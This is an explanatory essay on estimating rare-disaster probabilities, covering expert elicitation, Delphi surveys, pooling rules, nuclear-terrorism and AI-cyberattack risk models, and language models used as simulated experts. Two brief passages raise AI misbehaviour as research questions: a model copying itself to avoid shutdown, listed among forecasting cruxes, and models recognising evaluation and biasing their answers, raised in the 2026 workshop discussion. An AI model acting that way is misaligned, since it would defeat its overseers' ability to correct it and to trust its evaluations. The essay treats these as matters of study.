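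A fair comparison has to test the weights on questions that the analyst did not use to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, setting the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies because their ranges were much narrower, although their calibration was somewhat worse than that of equal weights. That trade-off is doubtful for rare disasters, where the greatest danger is that the truth lies outside the range.

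These tests also used seeds to predict performance on other seeds, which resemble one another but may not resemble questions about a catastrophe. Hanea and Nane prefer seeds on the same subject as the target question, with answers that will appear soon after the experts respond, such as figures from an official report due next month. Their last resort is past results from a neighbouring subject. No direct data existed for a study of a parasite newly found in one oyster species, so the seeds concerned the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the original species.

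Hanea and Nane say that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. And in two studies, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This is discouraging for estimating the risk of catastrophes, which often happen because several safeguards fail together.

Cooke and Goossens reply that a question is suitable for expert judgement only if relevant measurements exist. For example, nobody deliberately measures how poisonous a substance is to humans, but experiments on other species provide seeds. If no relevant seeds exist, they think the analyst should replace performance weighting with a more modest aim, such as a survey of what experts believe or a panel with equal numbers from each interested group. By this standard, flood damage can be a suitable subject for expert judgement,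 but human extinction can't.

Another problem is that experts often give 0% as their lowest quantile when asked for a tiny percentage, and analysts may then add something like 0.00000001 to make the calculation work. This is harmless if the answer is probably around 2%. But if the dispute is about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, the number the analyst added partly determines the answer.

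A catastrophe is usually a yes-or-no event rather than a quantity. In the classical model's version for such events, experts sort them into probability bins, such as 0 to 10%. Hanea and Nane's *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (2019) cites a rule of thumb that each bin needs enough questions that at least four events are expected to occur and at least four are expected not to. By this rule, a bin centred on 5% needs 80 questions, one centred on 1% needs 400, and one centred on 0.1% needs 4,000.

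Hanea and Nane propose a score that needs fewer questions, because it compares only the total number of events that happened with the total the expert's probabilities implied. This means an expert's errors can cancel out. If she gives 95% to ten events that don't happen and 5% to ten that do, her probabilities imply ten events in total, and ten happened, so she gets a perfect score of 1 despite being wrong every time.

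### IDEA and Delphi

Experts can also learn from each other before anyone combines their answers. If some panel members count a near miss as an accident and others don't, averaging their estimates mixes the probabilities of two different events. A short conversation would settle the definition. But in a meeting that must end in agreement, people may defer to a senior colleague or stop mentioning their doubts.

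The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to give experts the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. As Hanea and Nane describe it, each expert first investigates the question and makes an estimate alone. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses the reasons and data behind them, while a facilitator discourages consensus. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The analyst combines the second estimates with a formula that weights experts either equally or by past performance.

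Discussion could make experts' errors more alike, but Hanea and Nane say that few researchers have studied this and even fewer have found it harmful.

The Delphi method keeps the experts anonymous throughout, so status has less influence. They answer a questionnaire, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. It is cheap to run with hundreds of people, though they can't question each other as freely as in a live discussion. Neither Delphi nor live discussion tests whether anyone's probabilities are accurate unless the organisers add seed questions.

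### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, ranging from toxic content to weapons. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

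For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally large intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

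The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards, and at least 5% for all 24 with them. The table gives the averages for the five risks the experts considered most severe overall.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
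| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Saeri and colleagues say that these averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They asked no seed questions, so we can't tell whether events the experts rate at 20% happen 20%, 2% or 40% of the time. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, indicates only how much the average might change with another group of similar experts. If the experts all share a bias, asking a thousand more would just narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

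The panel may have such a bias. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and through participants' referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Almost all participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and they rated the risks they specialised in. The team acknowledges that volunteers may be more worried than other experts and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

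The definition of catastrophe also covers events of very different severity. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, whereas a million deaths would be among the worst disasters of the century. An expert who says 20% may be thinking mainly of financial losses. In earlier tournaments that defined an AI catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, forecasters estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of one by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but a range that wide could include both 2% and 20%.

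Partition dependence, the tendency to move estimates towards an equal share for each option, may also have raised the numbers. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, and the averages for the two highest risks are close to that. This could be a coincidence, but the organisers could check by giving some experts three levels of harm and others eight.

Combining the risks as if they were independent would be wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they never asked about the combined risk and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Several categories also overlap, since an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

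The results are more useful for comparisons. The same people judged both scenarios, so a general tendency to give high numbers affects both, and the fall from 21.5% to 12% is some evidence that they expect safeguards to help. But high estimates have more room to fall, and different experts may have imagined different safeguards. The ranking is reliable only in broad terms, because dangerous capabilities and weapons are almost tied, and overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

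The team could easily have tested its panel by asking ten questions about figures due in December 2025, such as those in annual cybercrime reports and counts of AI incidents. It could then have checked the experts' answers within weeks of the last round. Very poor answers would have been a reason to discount the experts' percentages, though good ones wouldn't have proved that they could foresee a catastrophe.

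### Scoring people on what others will say

Ordinary rewards for accuracy can fail when the disaster being forecast would prevent payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the company will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The respondent will get nothing if the company goes bankrupt, so her best answer is zero whatever she believes.

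Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a way to pay forecasters without waiting to see whether the event happens. In reciprocal scoring, the organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score a forecast for 2050 as soon as both teams have answered. A forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully has a reason to do the same, because her best estimate of the truth is also her best prediction of their answer. This works only if the teams can't collude and don't know each other's starting opinions.

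Lehmann reviews a test that Karger and other researchers ran with 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts. Some had no reward for accuracy, some were scored on the true outcome, and the rest were scored on how well they predicted the answers of a separate group of superforecasters. Those scored on predicting the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no reward. But they knew they were predicting people with a strong record, so the test doesn't show what would happen if two ordinary panels predicted each other.

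Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied low-probability events with a related method that scores each person against a combination of other people's forecasts. Lehmann reports that this method improved accuracy over simply asking for forecasts, by about as much as a Brier score based on the outcome did.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet. Many are so complicated that respondents don't understand how to earn the reward. The simplest schemes, which reward people for matching one another's answers, encourage them to guess the majority opinion. In Lehmann's example, a player labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx" if she thinks the other player won't recognise the species.

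Scoring experts on how well they predict another team's median estimate could reward a shared error about rare disasters. Suppose everyone on both teams has read the same exaggerated report and thinks a disaster has a 10% chance, when the true figure is 0.1%. Each team predicts the other perfectly and gets the best possible score. A member who discovers the mistake and says 0.1% can expect a lower score unless she thinks the other team has discovered it too. Predicting a group's median protects against individual blunders, but not against a mistake that most of the group makes.

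Karger and colleagues accept that the teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where the scores reduce noise or bias or help to predict measurable outcomes. To check this, they would put the same question to forecasters in two forms, asking what will happen and what the other team will say. This comparison is possible for events in the next year or two, but whether the method still works for events decades away is unknown.

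### Sceptics and worried experts in long discussion

Two groups that disagree might converge if they have enough time to examine each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 AI sceptics and 11 participants concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

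Sceptical and concerned participants spent eight weeks considering whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
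|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Over those 80 hours, the median sceptic's estimate rose by as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would have raised it. Reaching 25% would have taken a ratio of about 333. The concerned group's median fell by more than the sceptics' rose, but the sceptics' arguments may not have been the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

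Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

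The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts, 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. The sceptics would become more worried if a model had these abilities, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did.

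The study included only twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show that such discussions always fail. But if one group still estimates 0.12% and the other 20% after months of work, a decision-maker who needs a single probability will have to combine the estimates by a rule.

### Choosing a pooling rule

Suppose three experts estimate the annual probability of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The mean is 10.4%, the median is 1%, and pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%. For the last method, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. Some forecasters then extremize the result, moving it further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the estimate falls to about 0.2%.

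| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest changed to 0 | Highest changed to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.4% | 10.3% | 20.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0 | 2.4% |
| The same, extremized (power 1.5) | 0.2% | 0 | 0.4% |

Different rules for combining estimates give results that differ by a factor of 50 for the same three estimates. Hanea and Nane point out that no rule can have every desirable property, so the choice depends on why the experts disagree and how much the analyst trusts them.

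The mean makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. She then has a one-in-three chance of facing a 30% risk, which contributes 10 of the 10.4 percentage points. But this also means that one careless or interested expert can raise the mean a lot. The analyst can give him less weight if she has grounds to. Cooke and Goossens quote advice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on earthquake studies that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if the aim is to represent the whole expert community. If the 30% estimate gets a weight of 1/100 and the other experts share the rest equally, the mean falls to 0.8%.

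The median is the safest choice when some experts may have misread the question or want to influence the result. An expert who already gives the highest estimate can't move the median by going higher. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was also more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But the median ignores an expert who gives 30% because he has seen a crack in the dam that the others missed. It also doesn't protect against bias if most of the panel share an interest in the result.

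The geometric mean of odds suits experts who all take the question seriously and differ by orders of magnitude, since it treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as one from 1% to 10%. It also gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after applying Bayes' rule to new evidence. For a report with a likelihood ratio of 10, the geometric method gives 14% in either order, while the mean gives 54% if she pools first and 30% if each expert updates first.

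The mean is also more consistent when a risk is split between causes. If each expert divides the risk equally between two mutually exclusive causes, the means for the two causes add up to the original 10.4%, while the geometric results add up to 1.5% instead of 1.6%.

A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Excluding zeros only partly solves the problem, because tiny estimates have almost the same effect. If the lowest estimate were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the pooled result would fall a hundredfold, to 0.016%. An analyst who uses the geometric mean should set a minimum, such as one in a million, before seeing the estimates.

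Extremizing is meant for experts who each hold a different piece of the evidence. If several people independently find reasons to think that an event is more likely than not, the group should be more confident than any one of them. This reasoning works when everyone starts near 50%, as on many questions about elections, but it can fail badly for rare events. Suppose three experts start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, so each estimates about 1%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1,000 and reach 50%, but extremizing the experts' shared estimate with a power of 1.5 gives 0.1%, the base rate they started from.

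An analyst should therefore extremize an estimate for a rare disaster only if she has tested the power on similar rare events, and there are seldom enough of them. It is usually better to ask the experts for their base rates and evidence, and to find out how much of the evidence they share. If they can't say, she can publish the three estimates beside the pooled figure of 1.6%, so that readers don't think the experts agreed on it.

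## Is it better to build the estimate from parts?

Every pooling rule requires each expert to give a single probability for the whole event. For a reactor meltdown, the expert has to weigh pump failures, operator errors and earthquakes all at once. An analyst can instead use decomposition, which means splitting the event into steps, estimating each one separately and calculating the probability of the whole event from those estimates. Rasmussen's team did this for reactors in the 1970s, and others have since done it for nuclear terrorism and for cyberattacks that use AI. The advantage is that there may be data on some of the steps even if the whole event has never happened.

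### Trees and networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what might happen next. Suppose a restaurant has a 10% chance each year of a long power cut. Its backup generator fails to start 5% of the time, and the alarm that should wake the owner fails 10% of the time. The food in the cold store spoils only if all three things happen, so the probability is 10% × 5% × 10%, or 0.05% a year.

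A fault tree starts with an outcome, such as spoiled food in a cold store, and works back to its causes. Causes that must all occur meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they meet at an OR gate, where the analyst works out the chance that none of them occurs and subtracts it from one. For example, if there is a 2% chance each year that someone leaves the cold store open overnight, and a 0.05% chance that the food spoils from other causes, the total is 1 − 0.9995 × 0.98, or about 2.05%.

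A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The owner could add a storm that floods the basement, with arrows to the mains supply, the generator and the alarm. If such a storm comes once in 100 years and disables all three, it adds about one percentage point to the risk, 20 times the figure from the event tree.

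The tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. It is also hard to get well-calibrated values for such tables from specialists, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

### A model of nuclear terrorism

In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, published a model of the risk that terrorists would set off a nuclear bomb. He estimated how many groups might try to get a weapon or the material for one, how often they would try, and how likely they were to succeed by theft, on the black market or with a state's help. He then estimated the chance that a successful group could make a working bomb and deliver it. His inputs gave a 29% chance of an attack within ten years.

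A simplified version with round numbers shows how sensitive such a result is. Suppose terrorists make 0.6 attempts a year to get nuclear material, 20% of the attempts succeed, 40% of the successful groups can build a bomb, and 70% of those can deliver it. Multiplying the four numbers gives 3.4% a year, or 29% over ten years.

| Inputs | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.4% | 29% |
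| Half as many attempts, the rest unchanged | 1.7% | 16% |
| All four a quarter lower | 1.1% | 10% |
| All four a quarter higher | 8.2% | 58% |
| All four halved | 0.2% | 2% |

No one has data that could distinguish a 40% chance of building a bomb from a 30% or 50% chance. Two equally reasonable analysts can therefore reach overall estimates of 10% and 58% if one is slightly optimistic at every step and the other slightly pessimistic.

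Bunn's 29% almost matches the average of 29.2% in Lugar's survey of security experts a year earlier. The match is weak confirmation, because Bunn's inputs were also a specialist's judgements, and he had long argued for better protection of nuclear material. The ten years then passed without an attack, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, which implied a 71% chance of no attack.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. In the simplified version, halving any one of the four inputs halves the annual risk, whatever the other three are. A government can therefore ask whether it is cheaper to halve the success rate of thefts or the chance of delivering a bomb, without first deciding whether the total is 10% or 58%.

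### How the multiplication goes wrong

An event tree contains only the routes its author thought of, and leaving any out makes the total too low. In the restaurant, the open door and the storm were each far more likely to spoil the food than the sequence in the tree. Analysts can add a "leak" term, an allowance for unlisted causes, but they have to guess its size. If the restaurant owner had thought only of the power cut, a leak of 1% a year would make up nearly all of her estimate.

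Multiplying also goes wrong when the steps are not independent. Suppose a burglar faces three locked doors and has a 10% chance of opening each lock. If the locks are independent, he gets through all three one time in 1,000. But suppose one burglar in ten is a locksmith who can open any of them, and the others can't open any. Each lock still stops 90% of burglars, but one in ten now gets through all three, which is 100 times as many.

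Here the burglar's skill is a common cause, like the tsunami that cut the power to three reactors at Fukushima. The expert can account for this by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. A burglar who has opened the first lock must be the locksmith, so the probabilities are 10%, 100% and 100%, and their product, 10%, is correct. This works only if the expert considers what each success implies about the attacker.

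A long chain of steps can make almost any event look impossible. The political scientist John Mueller counted about 20 obstacles that a nuclear terrorist would have to overcome. Even with a 50% chance of overcoming each, he put the chance of overcoming all of them at less than one in a million. Bunn's estimate for the same kind of attack is several hundred thousand times higher, partly because it covers every attempt in ten years, while Mueller's covers only one. But Mueller's calculation also uses 50% for every obstacle. A group that has passed the first ten has shown that it is unusually capable, so its chance at the next one should be well above 50%.

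The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. If she splits a step with a 50% chance of success into two, each half needs a chance of about 71% to leave the total unchanged. An analyst who defaults to 50% for uncertain steps will give both halves 50%, and the total falls to 25%. Splitting an event into alternative causes tends to raise the total instead, as it did when students estimated causes of death. An analyst with a stake in the answer can use either effect to move it in the direction she prefers.

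### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of an event only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the theory, the model or the arithmetic might be wrong. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

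The calculation supplies only the first of these terms, *P*(*X* | *A*). Suppose it gives 1 in a billion, and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The overall probability then depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument is seriously flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
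| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Someone who would otherwise have put the risk at 1% should therefore put it at about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Her estimate could stay near one in a billion only if she already believed, setting the argument aside, that the chance of disaster was at most about one in a million. That belief can't come from the calculation, so the calculation can't support an estimate of one in a billion by itself.

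A margin of error on the inputs doesn't cover a factor that the estimate wrongly leaves out. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the explosion. More precise measurements of everything else would not have corrected the forecast.

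Ord and his co-authors tested their idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists sometimes give extremely small figures for such experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a conference talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind that figure was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹². That is still tiny, but it is 10²⁸ times the 10⁻⁴⁰ limit.

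The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. If Bunn's model has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 2%, his 29% estimate falls only to about 24%. Some remote dangers still aren't worth worrying about after the correction, since many flaws are harmless and a disaster may be very unlikely even if the argument against it fails.

A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Engineers often add fixed requirements too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable.

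### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for building such estimates for AI risks. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage those risks, published it in December 2025. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the steps to cyberattacks.

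The analysts first narrowed 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack types to nine scenarios to model. These range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. One scenario is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

The second step is to break each scenario into parts:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

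The team then breaks down the chance of a successful attack by stage, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. The model joins the stages with an AND gate, meaning that the attack succeeds only if every stage does. Experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one has.

In the third step, the analysts set a baseline by estimating every part for attackers who get no useful help from AI. In the fourth, they choose indicators of how capable an AI model is. The team used two sets of test problems, Cybench (40 security puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

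In the fifth step, experts estimate how much an AI model would change each part of the baseline. They learn the hardest test problem the model can solve, then give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They do this for about five problems of increasing difficulty. Analysts can apply these estimates to later AI models once they know the models' test results.

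In the last step, a computer simulation combines the experts' estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Small changes at each stage can multiply into a large one. Suppose that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 60 attempts, 3% and $220,000, the expected damage rises to about $47.5 million, or 2.4 times as much, although no single figure has risen by more than half.

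According to Murray and his co-authors, smaller parts of a scenario are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But experts asked about a narrow step may each picture a different kind of attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. A broad question, such as whether a state would manage to get into a network at all, lets experts allow for routes that nobody has listed. The team therefore stops splitting when choosing the sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

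The method still omits some things that matter for rare disasters. The team set the leak term to zero for simplicity, though it accepted that the model did not include every path to success. It also did not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though easier attacks should attract more criminals. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, which can leave out a rare attack that does enormous damage. Murray and colleagues say this omission probably makes the total too low when such attacks account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling them separately.

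### What nine experts and nine models produced

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the fifth step, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware against small companies. That model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round of the IDEA protocol. For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

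The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. Some experts were no less confident when they were far from their colleagues. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, which the expert apparently hadn't considered, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

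In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs sending deceptive emails. Expected damage would rise further if AI could solve all the test problems. No single part of the calculation accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, the team calculates the average as:

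average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100 has an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert thinks that AI helps the attacker and raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 6 to 18, the average falls by almost half, to 12. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges like this, so the two falls in damage are poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

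Human and simulated experts can be compared directly only on ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. When the parts were multiplied together, the human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a minority of very high values produced much of it.

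Murray and his co-authors advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the models can help people compare risks and see where they disagree. The ransomware results support the second use, since the main dispute is about how many attacks there will be and how much they will cost, rather than how often an attack succeeds.

### Where the baselines come from

SaferAI took its baseline figures from the cybersecurity press, government agencies, police forces, consultancies and companies that sell security products. Most of the data were two or three years old, from before attackers made much use of AI. One expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

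The team tested this kind of review by changing three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and a reviewer who can spot a planted error may still accept a figure that is wrong throughout the industry's own reports.

Such errors are likely for several reasons. Criminals rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows how many attempts they make for each success. Victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it. Security companies see many attacks, but they have a stake in what they report.

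Surveys of victims can also mislead, because a few answers can dominate the total. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, showed this in their 2011 paper *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Florêncio and Herley found signs that in most surveys a small minority of unverified answers, sometimes only one or two, produced most of the total.

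Exaggerated answers push a survey's estimate up, because nobody can report a negative loss to offset an invented one. Honest answers can mislead too. If one person in 5,000 loses $50,000, a survey of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of including no victims, which would make the estimated loss zero. If it includes one victim, the estimate is five times too high. A company that wants to show how serious cybercrime is can quote the survey that included a victim.

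These problems affect some of SaferAI's results more than others. If the baseline damage per attack is ten times too high, the expected damage in dollars will be too. The proportional increase due to AI may still be right, because the same error appears in the figures with and without AI. But that error cancels only if the faulty baseline didn't influence the experts' estimates of the change, and they all saw it before answering.

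### Language models as experts

A panel of specialists is expensive and can take months, but a language model can answer the same questions within minutes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested how good its answers are. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report, so the test was not independent. In each panel, one language model played five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In the full procedure, the simulated specialists went through the rounds of a Delphi study.

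The true probability of a successful cyberattack is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz used a substitute with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a set of security tests and asked the panel to estimate it in a single round from other systems' results. The table gives the results for two of the models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The last column shows the error from guessing the average of the other results.

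| Test | Correlation with true rates | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

The accuracy came mostly from information the models already had about the named AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the tests, the correlations within each type of task fell to 0.30 or below. The panels' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases.

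An error of five percentage points is small when success rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, but for a disaster with a probability of 0.1%, it would be 50 times the true figure. The panel also mostly estimated values that lay among known ones. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, and forecasting an unprecedented disaster is closer to that case.

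Comparisons with human panels gave similar results. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of human experts differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of those groups by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. On the ransomware questions, both models were close to the human experts on probabilities but further from them on the number of attackers and attempts. In a study of rising sea levels, both models estimated that melting ice would add about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120.

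Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement to the wording of a question. The briefing gave 30% as the share of ransomware victims who pay and $550,000 as the amount they pay. When asked about the size of the ransom, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A human panel could make the same mistake, but reconvening it to answer a reworded question would be much harder.

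However, five simulated experts provide less independent information than five people. When one language model simulated different specialists, their estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after they had read a summary of the panel's answers. When two different models simulated the same specialist, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 afterwards. Most of the agreement within a panel therefore comes from using one model, and analysts would learn more from adding a second model than from adding more simulated specialists.

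Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling had further reservations. Jackson and colleagues describe a danger of circularity, because the models estimating the risk are built in the same way as the models being assessed. As AI systems become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if it is equally accurate.

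Other criticisms apply whoever supplies the numbers. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although five inputs have ten pairs that could be linked, and ten inputs have 45. Extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Nobody can check the models against AI catastrophes that have not happened, although experiments can test individual steps, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps beginners with a task. Some of these criticisms come from people who build such models, since Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work, co-wrote the workshop paper.

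The workshop paper recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. If two models give different estimates of the expected damage but rank three precautions in the same order, a company can still choose among the precautions. A regulator who has to decide whether a risk exceeds a legal limit needs more than a ranking. Participants thought that many of the models give something like a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways a disaster could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

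## What is known about theft of AI model weights, and who says so?

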